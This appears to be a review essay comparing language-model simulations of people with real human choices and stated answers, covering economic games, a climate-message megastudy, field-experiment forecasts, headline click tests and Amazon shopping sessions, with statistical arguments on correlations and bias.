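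In one forecasting experiment, GPT-4 erred in the same direction as people but by different amounts. Participants predicted the next day's demand from past figures, and the researchers measured how strongly each forecast moved after an error. The ideal response is 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it keeps shifting. People scored 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted in the first case and underreacted slightly in the second. GPT-4 scored 0.16 and 0.33. The study counts both results as successful replications, but GPT-4 was much closer than people to the ideal when demand was stable and much further from it when demand was shifting.

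### Interviews and game choices

The personas in these studies were thin or absent, so a fuller description of each person might help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) offers the best test of this. It comes from the project behind the early interview twins, and a revised version reports results with Claude Opus 5.5. After the interview, participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances. They also played five games for real money: the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. They did everything again two weeks later, which shows how consistently people repeat their own answers.

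| What the prediction used | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information: the sample's most common answer, or its average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interview and the other answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between a generic guess and people's own consistency for survey answers, but none of it for paid choices. The correlation between simulated and real game choices was lower with this richer information (0.45 to 0.50) than with demographic facts or a short self-description (0.56 and 0.57). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) still cites the original twins as having predicted game behaviour about as well as survey answers, a claim the revised results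 no longer support.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they act on those values when money and reputation are involved. The interviews and questionnaires consist of statements, and they help predict other statements.

The simulated players also erred in the opposite direction from GPT-4's forecasts. On average, their choices were closer to the most profitable ones than people's were. When the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' responses, its simulated players instead contributed too much. The trained model's average error in the games was lower, at 0.24, because it gave nearly every player the same choice.

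### Eleven climate messages and one real task

Games measure what people do with money in an artificial setting. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated a climate experiment that recorded the same people's attitudes and an action that required effort. The experimenters randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. Some interventions gave reasons, such as the fact that 99% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, mainly because of human activity. Others described changing social norms, or asked participants to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years.

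Li and Ji put three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. Two were self-reports, in which participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. The third measured action through the Work for Environmental Protection Task, a web-based procedure that its designers call "consequential". Participants' work on the task counted towards planting between zero and eight real trees.

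Li and Ji gave three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, a profile of every participant with their age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political position and estimate of the level of agreement among climate scientists. For treated participants, the prompt also included the text of the intervention. The models predicted each outcome in a separate run. The table compares the models' errors with those of an ordinary linear regression that used the same profiles.

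| Average error, in points out of 100 | Belief | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, three models | 16–18 | 15–17 | 41–43 |
| Individuals, regression | 15 | 14 | 40 |
| Treatment effects, three models | 7–13 | 3–7 | 9–17 |
| Treatment effects, regression | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The models predicted individuals' responses nearly as well as the regression did, even though the regression was fitted to 80% of the human responses and the models were given none. Both were poor at predicting action. The models' country averages were also close to the human averages for belief, but not for action. GPT-4o-mini overestimated action by about 14 points and Gemini by 8, while Claude underestimated it by 13.

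The treatment effects are the more important failure, because a campaign designer wants to know which message works. Part of the error for action comes from the human data. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each human average rests on about 80 people. Individual action scores vary by at least 40 points or so, which gives each estimated effect a standard error of about

40 × √(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 6.3 points

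Even someone who knew the true effects would appear to be wrong by about 5 points on average. The models' errors of 9 to 17 points are clearly larger, but a good part of the regression's 7-point error could be noise.

Changing the prompts did not reliably solve the problem. One method showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. In a development sample, this reduced the error in predicting individuals' action from 40 to 38 points. In the full test, it raised Claude's error in predicting treatment effects on action from about 8 points to 44. A researcher who checked only the individual predictions would have adopted this method, even though it made the forecasts of the messages' effects useless.

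Another method had the model reason about the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of duty before predicting the answer. It cut the average error in treatment effects by 34% to 41%, but almost all of the improvement was in belief and policy support.

GPT-4o-mini also exaggerated the effect on belief more for interventions that depend on imagination or emotion, such as writing the letter (by about 10 points), than for those based on group norms (by about 3 points). Li and Ji suggest that a model can detect what makes an argument persuasive because it is in the text, while writing the letter affects people through an experience that differs from person to person and leaves little trace in writing. When they removed the persuasive parts of three messages, the model's exaggerated effects on belief and policy support shrank, but its predictions for action followed no clear pattern.

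### Attitudes and actions that agree too well

The correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees was only 0.11 among the human participants. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples, and 0.75 when the model reasoned about values first. The last method assumes that behaviour follows from values and beliefs, so the stronger correlation is unsurprising. With this method, the correlation between an intervention's effect on belief and its effect on action was also much higher than in people, at 0.82 compared with −0.03.

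Li and Ji instructed the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately, but this did not consistently improve the predicted effects on action. They then told it that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. The error fell from 1.36 to 1.20 points for the message about scientific agreement and barely changed for the message about norms. For the letter from one's future self, it rose from 0.24 to 0.88 points because the model now underestimated the effect.

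It would be easy to conclude that models confuse what people believe with what they do. But some of the excess agreement would appear even in a good forecast. A forecaster who knows only someone's profile has to predict the same thing for everyone with that profile, and so leaves out the individual variation that keeps belief and action apart. Suppose the profile explains a share R²_B of the differences in belief and R²_A of the differences in action, and whatever it doesn't explain is unrelated. Then

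correlation in people = correlation between forecasts × √(R²_B × R²_A)

Suppose the profile explained 25% of the differences in belief and 5% of the differences in action. Forecasts of belief and action could then correlate perfectly even if the correlation in people were only 0.11. These invented percentages show that a correlation of 0.75 between forecasts could be reasonable. But a researcher would be wrong to treat the forecasts as a population of simulated people and count, for example, how many believers fail to act.

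Evidence on misinformation fits this account. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys, two American and one South Korean, in which people rated false claims and said how willing they were to share them. Belief and willingness to share correlated at 0.34 to 0.61 in people and 0.74 to 0.96 in simulations. Sharing was self-reported, so the stronger correlation in simulations is between two *stated* answers and can't come only from a failure to distinguish what people say from what they do.

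In the same study, the profiles explained 7% of the variation in people's belief in false health claims and 83% of the variation in the simulated answers with the original prompt. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models before calculating these figures, which removes random variation and makes both results look more extreme. The simulated answers also depended heavily on attitudes, such as trust in science, and very little on information about the people with whom a participant discussed the news, although both kinds of information helped to predict the human answers.

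Two other studies seem to address the same issue but measure something else.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Human data on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Ji | Belief and trees, person by person | Real effort |
| Choi and colleagues | Belief and willingness to share, person by person | Self-report |
| Mannekote and colleagues | A model's claims about people and its own role-played transfers | None |
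| Li and colleagues | Questionnaires and choices, from separate studies | Classed as observable actions |

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found too little consistency between what models predicted and how they role-played. They asked Llama and Gemma models how traits such as age or openness affect the amount people send in the trust game, where the first player can send money that is tripled and the second player decides how much to return. Then the models played the first role as 50 different personas. The models' predicted ranking of each trait's levels by amount sent often failed to match the ranking in the role-play. The median rank correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording. These figures are rough, because a trait with only two levels, such as citizenship, can score only 1 or −1.

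This is compatible with the climate result, because a model may describe the general influence of age badly and still make each simulated person's belief and action agree too closely. The study does show that asking a model how people behave can give different answers from having it act as those people. The contrast between GPT-4's forecasts and the interview twins also suggests this.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, scored twelve models on 30 tests taken from published research. One behavioural test came from an experiment in which people could keep an anonymous $10 gift card or exchange it for a $12 card that was traceable. With basic demographic personas, the models averaged 66 out of 100 for attitudes and 56 for behaviour, which looks like the familiar gap. The two scores are not comparable, however. The attitude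 score measures how close the simulated answers come to the published ones. When a simulated effect has the right direction, the behaviour score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

where r is how many times as common the behaviour is in one condition as in the other, up to a limit of 100. The size of the human effect doesn't appear in the formula. A simulation with no effect at all scores 50, and one that scores 95 must make the behaviour about 63 times as common. A high score therefore rewards exaggeration, which is a known weakness of simulations.

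### Four explanations for the errors

Models may make these errors because they imitate what people say. Li and Ji suggest that people usually describe their behaviour as following from their reasons, and seldom record when it didn't. A model trained on such accounts would predict that attitudes and actions match. This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-4's generous dictators and the overestimates of tree planting by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, but not Claude's underestimate. None of these studies collected comparable people's answers about what they would do in a hypothetical version of the same task, so none can show that a model's wrong predictions match what people say they would do.

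Companies also train models to give helpful and acceptable answers, and Capraro and colleagues suspect that this made GPT-4 overestimate human altruism. The training could also explain why GPT-4o gave away half of its money and would settle for almost nothing. It fits less well with the interview twins, which used a recent commercial model and leaned towards earning the most money. Comparing the same model before and after this training would be the decisive test, but these studies don't include one.

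Weak models are certainly part of the explanation. The climate study used small ones, and in the business experiments the smallest Qwen model failed in six of nine cases, while the largest succeeded in seven. But Claude Opus 5.5, which is far more capable than any model in the climate study, predicted individual game choices no better than the sample average did. In the security benchmark, small models often beat larger ones from the same family, and extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5. These results are weak evidence, though, because the benchmark's behaviour score is flawed.

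The last possibility is that real choices are hard to predict. This explains much of the error in predicting individuals. The regression, trained on thousands of real responses, still missed people's climate action by 40 points, and predictions from a person's own earlier choices in the games were off by 0.21, not far below the 0.28 of a generic guess. But individual unpredictability largely cancels out in averages over many people, so it can't explain why GPT-4 overestimated dictators' giving by 12 percentage points or why GPT-4o-mini overestimated climate action by 14 points.

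## Simulations compared with field experiments and records of behaviour

Paid games and tree-planting tasks record real choices, but in settings that researchers built for the study. A field experiment assigns people to treatments in a place where they would be choosing anyway, such as a clinic or a news feed. Websites also log clicks and purchases without any experiment. Both field experiments and website logs record R on a large scale. To compare either with a model, a researcher has to decide what to ask the model, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

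### Many treatments, one outcome

A megastudy tests many treatments at once on the same outcome, as the climate experiment with 11 interventions did. The project behind the 70 American survey experiments also has an archive of megastudies, some surveys and some field experiments. In the 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.47 in the survey megastudies and 0.27 in the field megastudies. Among statistically significant effects, GPT-4 got the direction right 79% of the time for surveys and 64% for field experiments, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

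A model that reproduced what people say but not what they do would show a drop like this. The study's method makes that explanation more tempting, because it compared a simulated intention (M) with a benchmark of actual behaviour (R). The researchers asked GPT-4 how likely the person it was simulating would be to get vaccinated, then compared changes in that likelihood with changes in actual vaccinations.

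Suppose one reminder raises the simulated likelihood of getting vaccinated from 60 to 66 out of 100, and another raises it only to 63. The first reminder is then predicted to lead to more vaccinations. This prediction could be wrong because GPT-4 mispredicted what people would say after reading the reminders, or because people who say they are more likely to get vaccinated often don't get vaccinated. The correlation of 0.27 reflects both kinds of error.

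The field megastudies also differed from the surveys in ways that have nothing to do with stated and revealed preferences. Their treatments were less often text, so the researchers had to put into words something that people had seen or done, and some treatments were hard to describe. The effects of the treatments were also closer together, which lowers a correlation even if the predictions are just as accurate. If s is the spread of the true effects, e is the spread of the prediction errors, and the errors are unrelated to the true effects, then

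r = 1 / √(1 + (e/s)²)

A correlation of 0.47 means that the errors are about 1.9 times as spread out as the true effects. If the errors stay the same size and the true effects are half as spread out, the ratio becomes 3.8 and the correlation falls to 0.26. So a narrower range of effects could alone explain the whole difference in correlation between the two kinds of study. Nobody can tell from these two correlations how much of the drop comes from the difference between intentions and actions. To find out, researchers would need megastudies that record both intentions and actions after the same treatments, and a separate simulation of each.

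The 2026 *Nature* version expands this archive to 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were again lower than for the 70 survey experiments, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This suggests the task is hard for anyone, though the experts may share the model's weakness if they too judge a treatment by how convincing it sounds.

Even a weak correlation has some practical value. Suppose a health department can afford only one of ten reminders, and their true effects follow a bell curve. The best of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the department picks the reminder with the highest predicted effect, and the predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.27, it gains on average 0.27 × 1.54, or about 0.42 standard deviations. That is better than choosing at random, but almost three-quarters less than a real megastudy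 could gain.

### Choosing among three conclusions

A researcher can also leave out the simulated people and ask a model what an experiment found. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, did this for 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, school incentives and household finance. They used Claude 3 Opus to extract each experiment's aim, treatments, duration, participants, outcomes and procedure, and then its conclusions. Claude also wrote two false alternatives to each conclusion. For example, if a paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated.

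OpenAI's models then read the description and picked one of the three options, doing this 20 times for each of 1,261 conclusions. GPT-4o was right 75% of the time when it answered directly and 78% when it first listed the factors that should decide the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61% and 68%.

Guessing at random would score 33%, but that score is easy to beat. Published conclusions usually report an effect, so a model that always rejected "no relationship" would mostly be choosing between two directions. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can predict the size of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A correct answer can therefore be no help to a government deciding whether the training is worth its cost.

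The models got 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time, so asking again would seldom have exposed a mistake. Chen and colleagues examined whether the subject and tone of each conclusion explained the errors, and found some links with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But these factors explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy. For GPT-4o with the reasoning step, the most accurate combination, the factors together did not explain a statistically significant share of the variation.

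Many of the results could have been in the models' training data. The experiments appeared in journals between 2000 and 2024, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy was highest for the papers from 2024, after that cutoff. But economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them, so a 2024 publication date is weak evidence that the results were absent from the training data. The 78% is best read as a combined score for recall and prediction.

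### Forecasts made before the results were public

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, provides a much stronger safeguard against models recalling published results. Economists often register the plan of a trial before they run it. Vivalt gave these plans to several models without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She kept only studies whose findings first became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. She also asked the models to flag any results they recalled. They flagged none from the studies she kept, but did recall some from studies she had excluded because of earlier disclosures.

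The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, most of them randomised trials. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than 3 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome where half of people choose yes. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

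Small errors are easier to achieve when most effects are small, so comparing Astra's error with that of a simple rule is more informative than the error alone. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Part of each error comes from chance variation in the human results. In the studies where Vivalt could subtract that part, the errors were 0.0145 and 0.0383, so Astra's was about 62% lower. Astra's forecasts were also close to the right size on average. When it forecast an effect 0.10 standard deviations larger in one case than in another, the real difference was about 0.086.

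GPT-4's megastudy predictions seem less accurate than these forecasts, but the model isn't the only difference between the two tasks. Vivalt's questions cover many kinds of intervention, so a forecaster can gain a lot of accuracy just by telling trials with large effects from trials with small ones. In a megastudy, the treatments all aim at one outcome and may differ only slightly. Astra also received detailed plans, and Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. Economic trials often measure outcomes with survey questions as well as records of behaviour, so the pooled error isn't a score for R alone.

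The forecasts also don't require a simulated participant to say anything. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes forecasting a countable result, such as the ballots for a candidate, from measuring public opinion, which he calls much less real. He thinks language models are excellent at the first but doubts that simulated people can do the second. A forecaster may use anything that helps, including past trials of similar programmes. It can predict low take-up of an offer without representing what any of the people want. Vivalt's results are therefore encouraging for predicting R, but they don't show that simulated participants behave like real ones.

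### Clicks on headlines

News websites have run many small experiments that record readers' behaviour. Between 2013 and 2015, the American site Upworthy ran 32,487 tests that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted their clicks. A click takes only a moment, but it is a real choice rather than an answer to a questionnaire.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used 417 of these tests to ask whether headlines phrased as questions get more clicks than other headlines. They gave GPT-4o-mini one headline at a time, asked it to predict the share of typical Upworthy readers on Facebook who would click, and averaged ten answers. This too is a forecast rather than role-play. They also calibrated the predictions, correcting them with real click rates, using a straight-line fit and two more flexible machine-learning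 methods. They learned the correction for each test from other tests.

| Estimate | Effect of a question, in clicks per 10,000 views | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −11.6 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −4.5 | 39% |
| Corrected with a straight line | −5.6 | 48% |
| Corrected with gradient-boosted trees | −7.2 | 62% |
| Corrected with a random forest | −7.9 | 68% |

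The model correctly predicted that questions put readers off, but its estimate of the effect was less than half the actual size. Persson and colleagues conclude that the flexible corrections close the gap, because the remaining differences from the human effect are within the margin of error. The corrected estimates are still about a third too small, however, and 417 tests are too few to show whether that shortfall is real or due to chance.

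*When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for engineers published by Spotify, where the three researchers work, warns that anyone who relied on the raw predictions would think treatments less than half as effective as they are. This warning generalises from the 39%, which comes from one feature of headlines and one small model, and another feature could give a different figure. Spotify's description of Upworthy as a nearly ideal test is better supported, since the treatments are short texts, the outcome is a simple yes or no, and models are trained on a great deal of text about what makes headlines engaging.

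Persson and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o-mini had memorised the archive. They gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, and its completions shared very few words with the originals. The model could still have learned general advice about writing headlines, but it is fair to use such advice in making forecasts.

Asking a model about the wrong quality can give a precise but irrelevant answer. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly Upworthy headlines told readers what they would get, and compared the ratings with clicks in 183 tests. The reliability was 0.93 for the model's ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, where 1 means no random error. But a headline can attract clicks by holding back its point, so a reliable measure of clarity may not predict them.

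### Why some effects come out too large and others too small

GPT-4's simulated effects were roughly twice as large as the real ones in the 70 survey experiments, while GPT-4o-mini underestimated the effect of question headlines. The evidence suggests that these errors depend more on how researchers posed the question than on whether the effect was on statements or behaviour.

Persson and colleagues attribute the small headline effect to random variation in the model's answers. Their argument begins with the correction. To calibrate, they fit a line that predicts real clicks from the model's predictions. If the predictions contain random noise, the line comes out too flat, and the corrected effect shrinks to a fraction of its proper size:

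R_K = V / (V + σ²/K)

V is the variance of the model's underlying predictions after allowing for other known features of the test. σ² is the variance of the noise in one answer, and K is the number of answers averaged. R_K is a reliability ratio and is unrelated to R, the real choice. If V and σ² are equal, a single answer recovers half the effect, while the average of ten recovers 91%.

This explains how noise can weaken a calibrated estimate, but not why the raw estimate was too small. The raw estimate is the average prediction for questions minus the average for other headlines. Noise that averages zero makes this difference less certain without pulling it towards zero. The raw estimate moved closer to the human one as Persson and colleagues averaged more answers, but under their assumptions about noise, averaging doesn't change its expected value. In the artificial data they generated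 to test their theory, the raw estimate was too large, at about 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, because the simulated outcomes were on a different scale from the human ones. GPT-4o-mini's typical predictions for the two kinds of headline must have been too close together.

One likely reason is that the tasks differ. In most survey simulations, the model answers as a person who has just read a persuasive message. The message takes up much of the prompt, and simulated participants respond to it in much the same way, whereas real participants skim, forget or disagree. The headline model instead had to forecast a click rate for a whole audience. It saw each headline alone, with instructions that gave 0.80% as an example answer, and its estimates may have stayed near a rate that seemed normal.

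Other forecasts partly fit this explanation. GPT-4's forecasts for dictator games understated the effects of changes in the rules and wording, but Astra's forecasts of economic trials were slightly too large. Forecasting seems to reduce the exaggeration found in role-play, but it doesn't always produce an underestimate.

The choice of units also affects the comparison, because the narrow spread of simulated answers inflates standardized effects. Persson and colleagues avoided this inflation by comparing click rates directly. The inflation can't explain all of the exaggeration in surveys, though, because GPT-4's effects in the 70 survey experiments were also too large when measured in points on the answer scale.

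Researchers could settle much of this by having one model both role-play participants and forecast the results of the same experiments, some measuring stated responses and others actual behaviour. Until then, the factor of 0.56 that shrinks GPT-4's survey effects to the right size should not be applied to behaviour. For the headlines, the estimate is already too small, at 39% of the human effect, and multiplying it by 0.56 would reduce it to 22%.

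### One shopper's next click

Averages over thousands of readers hide most of the differences between individuals. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict what individual Amazon shoppers would do next. The data cover 31,865 sessions by 3,526 users who had agreed to join a trial of a new feature. At each step, the model received a simplified version of the current page and everything the shopper had done so far in the session, and had to produce the next action, such as clicking a particular link, typing a search or leaving the site.

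The researchers also scored how well each model predicted whether the session would end in a purchase. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. A perfect score is 100%.

| Model | Next action correct | Purchase prediction (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 11.86% | 20.01% |
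| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, instructions only | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real sessions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real sessions with invented reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

The best general model predicted about one action in eight correctly. A shopping page offers dozens of things to click, so even a person watching the shopper would often guess wrong. Lu and colleagues don't report how accurately people predict these actions, so it is unclear how much higher a score could be.

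Shoppers bought something in 4,432 of the sessions, or 14%. A rule that always predicted a purchase would catch every purchase and be right 14% of the time, giving it an F1 score of about 24% for purchase prediction. If purchases were as common in the test sessions, none of the models working from instructions alone beat that rule.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better, though newer models weren't reliably better within the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted 9.34% of actions, fewer than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

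Simulated shoppers can still be useful in groups. Persson and colleagues describe AgentA/B, a system that sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to two versions of Amazon's website that differed in details such as the layout of the filters. The difference between the versions was in the same direction as among real customers, although the simulated shoppers explored the site differently and were efficient or inefficient in different ways.

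### What training on behaviour adds

Training on real sessions raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, from 4.25% to 16.67%, higher than that of much larger models given only instructions. Lu and colleagues tested it on sessions it had not seen, but they don't describe keeping all of the test users' sessions out of training, so some of the gain may come from learning particular people's habits. The gain is still one of the clearest signs that records of behaviour contain information that general models lack or don't use.

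The model in the last row of the table was trained on an odd mixture of recorded actions and synthetic reasons for them. Logs don't record why someone clicked, so Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at each page and action and write a reason in the shopper's voice. If a shopper filtered for products with at least four stars, for example, the reason might be that they wanted comfortable clothes and were therefore looking for high ratings. Adding these reasons to the training data barely changed Qwen's accuracy on actions but clearly improved its purchase predictions. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, training on clicks alone lowered the purchase score from 8.60% to 4.73%, while training on clicks with reasons raised it to 33.99%.

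Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that a simulation should model why people act as well as what they do. The reasons help prediction, but they can't show why anyone clicked, because Claude wrote them after seeing the click. A model trained on them learns from real choices, but the reasons it gives for those choices are still invented. Claude's reasons may help simply by spelling out which parts of a long page are relevant to the next action. They also always fit the action, which people's own explanations often don't.

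Better prediction of ordinary behaviour also doesn't guarantee better prediction of treatment effects. Logs from a site whose filters were always on the left don't show what shoppers would do if the filters moved to the right. Persson and colleagues therefore expect training on a company's ordinary records to bring a model closer to its users' usual behaviour without teaching it how they respond to change. Similarly, in the climate study, the prompts with six similar people's answers improved predictions for individuals but made Claude's forecasts of the messages' effects much less accurate.

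Persson and colleagues instead recommend training on past experiments, keeping records from the treated and untreated groups distinct. They expect this to work best when the new treatment resembles the old ones. Upworthy had thousands of tests of a single kind to learn from, but most product teams, as Spotify notes, have a mixture of experiments from different parts of a product, and these may not record behaviour in the same way.

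## What a model of stated answers can show about real choices

Many researchers have no past experiments that recorded behaviour. They have a model whose predictions agree well with survey answers, and some evidence from elsewhere that survey answers agree with behaviour. Even when both kinds of agreement are fairly strong, the model may not predict behaviour well.

### How far two correlations determine a third

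Let a be the correlation between M and S, and b the correlation between S and R, both measured over the same units, such as the same 50 treatments. The correlation between M and R must then lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

To see why, put all three on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split M and R into a part that follows S and a remainder:

M = aS + √(1 − a²) U

R = bS + √(1 − b²) V

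U is whatever moves the model's answers apart from S, and V is whatever moves real choices apart from S. Neither is correlated with S, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

corr(M, R) = ab + c √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where c is the correlation between U and V. Since c can be anything from −1 to 1, the limits follow.

Suppose a is 0.85 and b is 0.5. Then ab is about 0.43, the square root is about 0.46, and the correlation between M and R can be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.88. The model could be useless for predicting choices, or it could predict them much better than people's own answers do.

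| c | What the model adds to S | Correlation between M and R |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Its departures from S are the exact opposite of those of real choices | −0.03 |
| −0.3 | It tends to depart from S in the wrong direction | 0.29 |
| 0 | Nothing: it knows about R only through S | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | Some information about R that S lacks | 0.56 |
| 1 | Its departures from S match those of real choices exactly | 0.88 |

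A positive correlation is guaranteed only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Here the sum is 0.97, which is slightly too low. With b at 0.5, a would have to exceed 0.87, and even then the correlation might be barely above zero.

A negative c is a realistic possibility. People tend to overstate how often they would choose the option that makes them look good, and models sometimes choose it even more often than people say they would, as seemed to happen with low-carbon heating. The model's rates would then be above the stated rates for the same options where the real rates are below them.

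The figures of 0.85 and 0.5 don't describe any existing model. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and stated answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.25 to 0.50 between human intentions and behaviour. The first correlation is across treatment effects and the others are across people, so putting 0.85 and 0.5 into one formula would be a mistake.

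Across people, a reasonable value for a might be the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins. With b still at 0.5, the limits are −0.75 and 0.95, so almost any correlation remains possible. Across treatments, a can be high, but researchers have rarely measured b, which could be very different from its value across people. For example, stated intentions to cycle may correlate with actual cycling across people because keen cyclists say they will cycle next month and then do so. A leaflet can still raise everyone's stated intention to cycle without changing how much anyone cycles.

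Even a perfect correlation between M and R would leave the level of the predictions unchecked, and errors in level multiply separately.

### What text records about behaviour

The value ab is correct for a model whose only information about R comes through S. The best objection to describing language models this way is that their training text covers much more than people's intentions. It also includes sales figures, results of field experiments, diaries, and complaints about unused gym memberships. A woman asked whether she would use a gym may sincerely say yes, but a model trained on thousands of accounts of people who stopped going in February might forecast her behaviour better than she does. In that case, c would be positive.

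*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes people's accounts of what they did, which are mostly straightforward, from their answers about what they will do, which express intentions or wishes that they often don't act on. Some people also keep online diaries that show how their behaviour changes over months or years, but such long records are rare in training data.

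Accounts of past behaviour are still statements, however. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, cite evidence that people's reports of their own environmental behaviour correlate only moderately with what they do. Text also leaves out much of what people fail to do. Someone who has never heard of a heating subsidy won't write about not claiming it. Kutzner and colleagues add that it is hard to instruct models trained to be helpful to imitate incapacity. People often miss out on an offer because they don't know about it or can't manage the process, so simulated people may accept offers more often than real people do.

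Models can nevertheless do more than imitate people's statements. GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of economic trials before they were public, with much smaller errors than a forecast of no effect. The models that Chen and colleagues tested usually picked the right conclusion of a field experiment, though they may have seen some of the results in training. But neither project compared its forecasts with people's answers to a hypothetical version of the same choice. A forecaster who knew what people would say, and assumed they would do it, might have scored well too. It remains unclear whether models can predict where people's actions will differ from their words.

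Some evidence suggests that models don't absorb human behaviour from text in any simple way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested how five models responded when the payoffs in a game were multiplied, with nothing real at stake. In human experiments, raising real stakes usually changes average behaviour only modestly. Contributions to a public good hardly change, and people give away a slightly smaller share in dictator games. Changing the units shifted the models' cooperation rate by up to 64 percentage points. The models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came at stakes too small for a person to notice the difference. The models could still have learned a distorted version of the human response. They were also playing the game themselves, and might have matched human behaviour more closely if asked to predict how people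 would play it.

*SimBench* (2025) shows that some tasks are harder for models to simulate than others, but leaves open whether the difference between saying and doing is the reason. It compares models with people on 20 datasets. The models were best at simulating opinions and attitudes, and worse at simulating choices between gambles and answers to moral dilemmas. The paper presents this as large-scale evidence of a "value-action gap". But the dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom an imaginary self-driving car should hit, so those answers are stated preferences too. The datasets also cover different questions and different people, which could explain why some were harder to simulate.

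### A test with matched conditions

To settle the question, researchers would have to give people the same choice in a hypothetical and a real form, and ask the model about both. For Poás, they would ask the model what share of visitors would *say* they would give and, in a separate run, what share would put money in the envelope. The human figures were 87% for the hypothetical choice and 48% for the real one. The table shows some answers a model might give.

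| "Would say they would give" | "Would give" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 87% | The model knows what people say and expects them to do it |
| 87% | 48% | It knows both, at least in this case |
| 48% | 48% | It knows what people do but doesn't expect them to overstate it |
| 87% | 65% | It expects a gap but underestimates it |

The test needs more than one case, because a model that has read about hypothetical bias could lower every stated figure and be right by luck. It should include choices where the bias is small or reversed, such as medical treatment or time spent in traffic, because lowering the figures would make those forecasts worse. Researchers could then calculate c across many choices, using the model's answers about behaviour as M. A value clearly above zero would mean that the model has information about real choices that isn't in people's own statements.

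Economists already know how to run the human half of such a test. Thirteen of the environmental studies reviewed by Haghani and colleagues compared a purely hypothetical version of the choices with one in which a randomly drawn choice was binding. In most such studies, participants paid with money they had received from the experimenters, so even the binding version differs from spending one's own money. A new test should use unpublished experiments, since the results of published ones may be in a model's training data.

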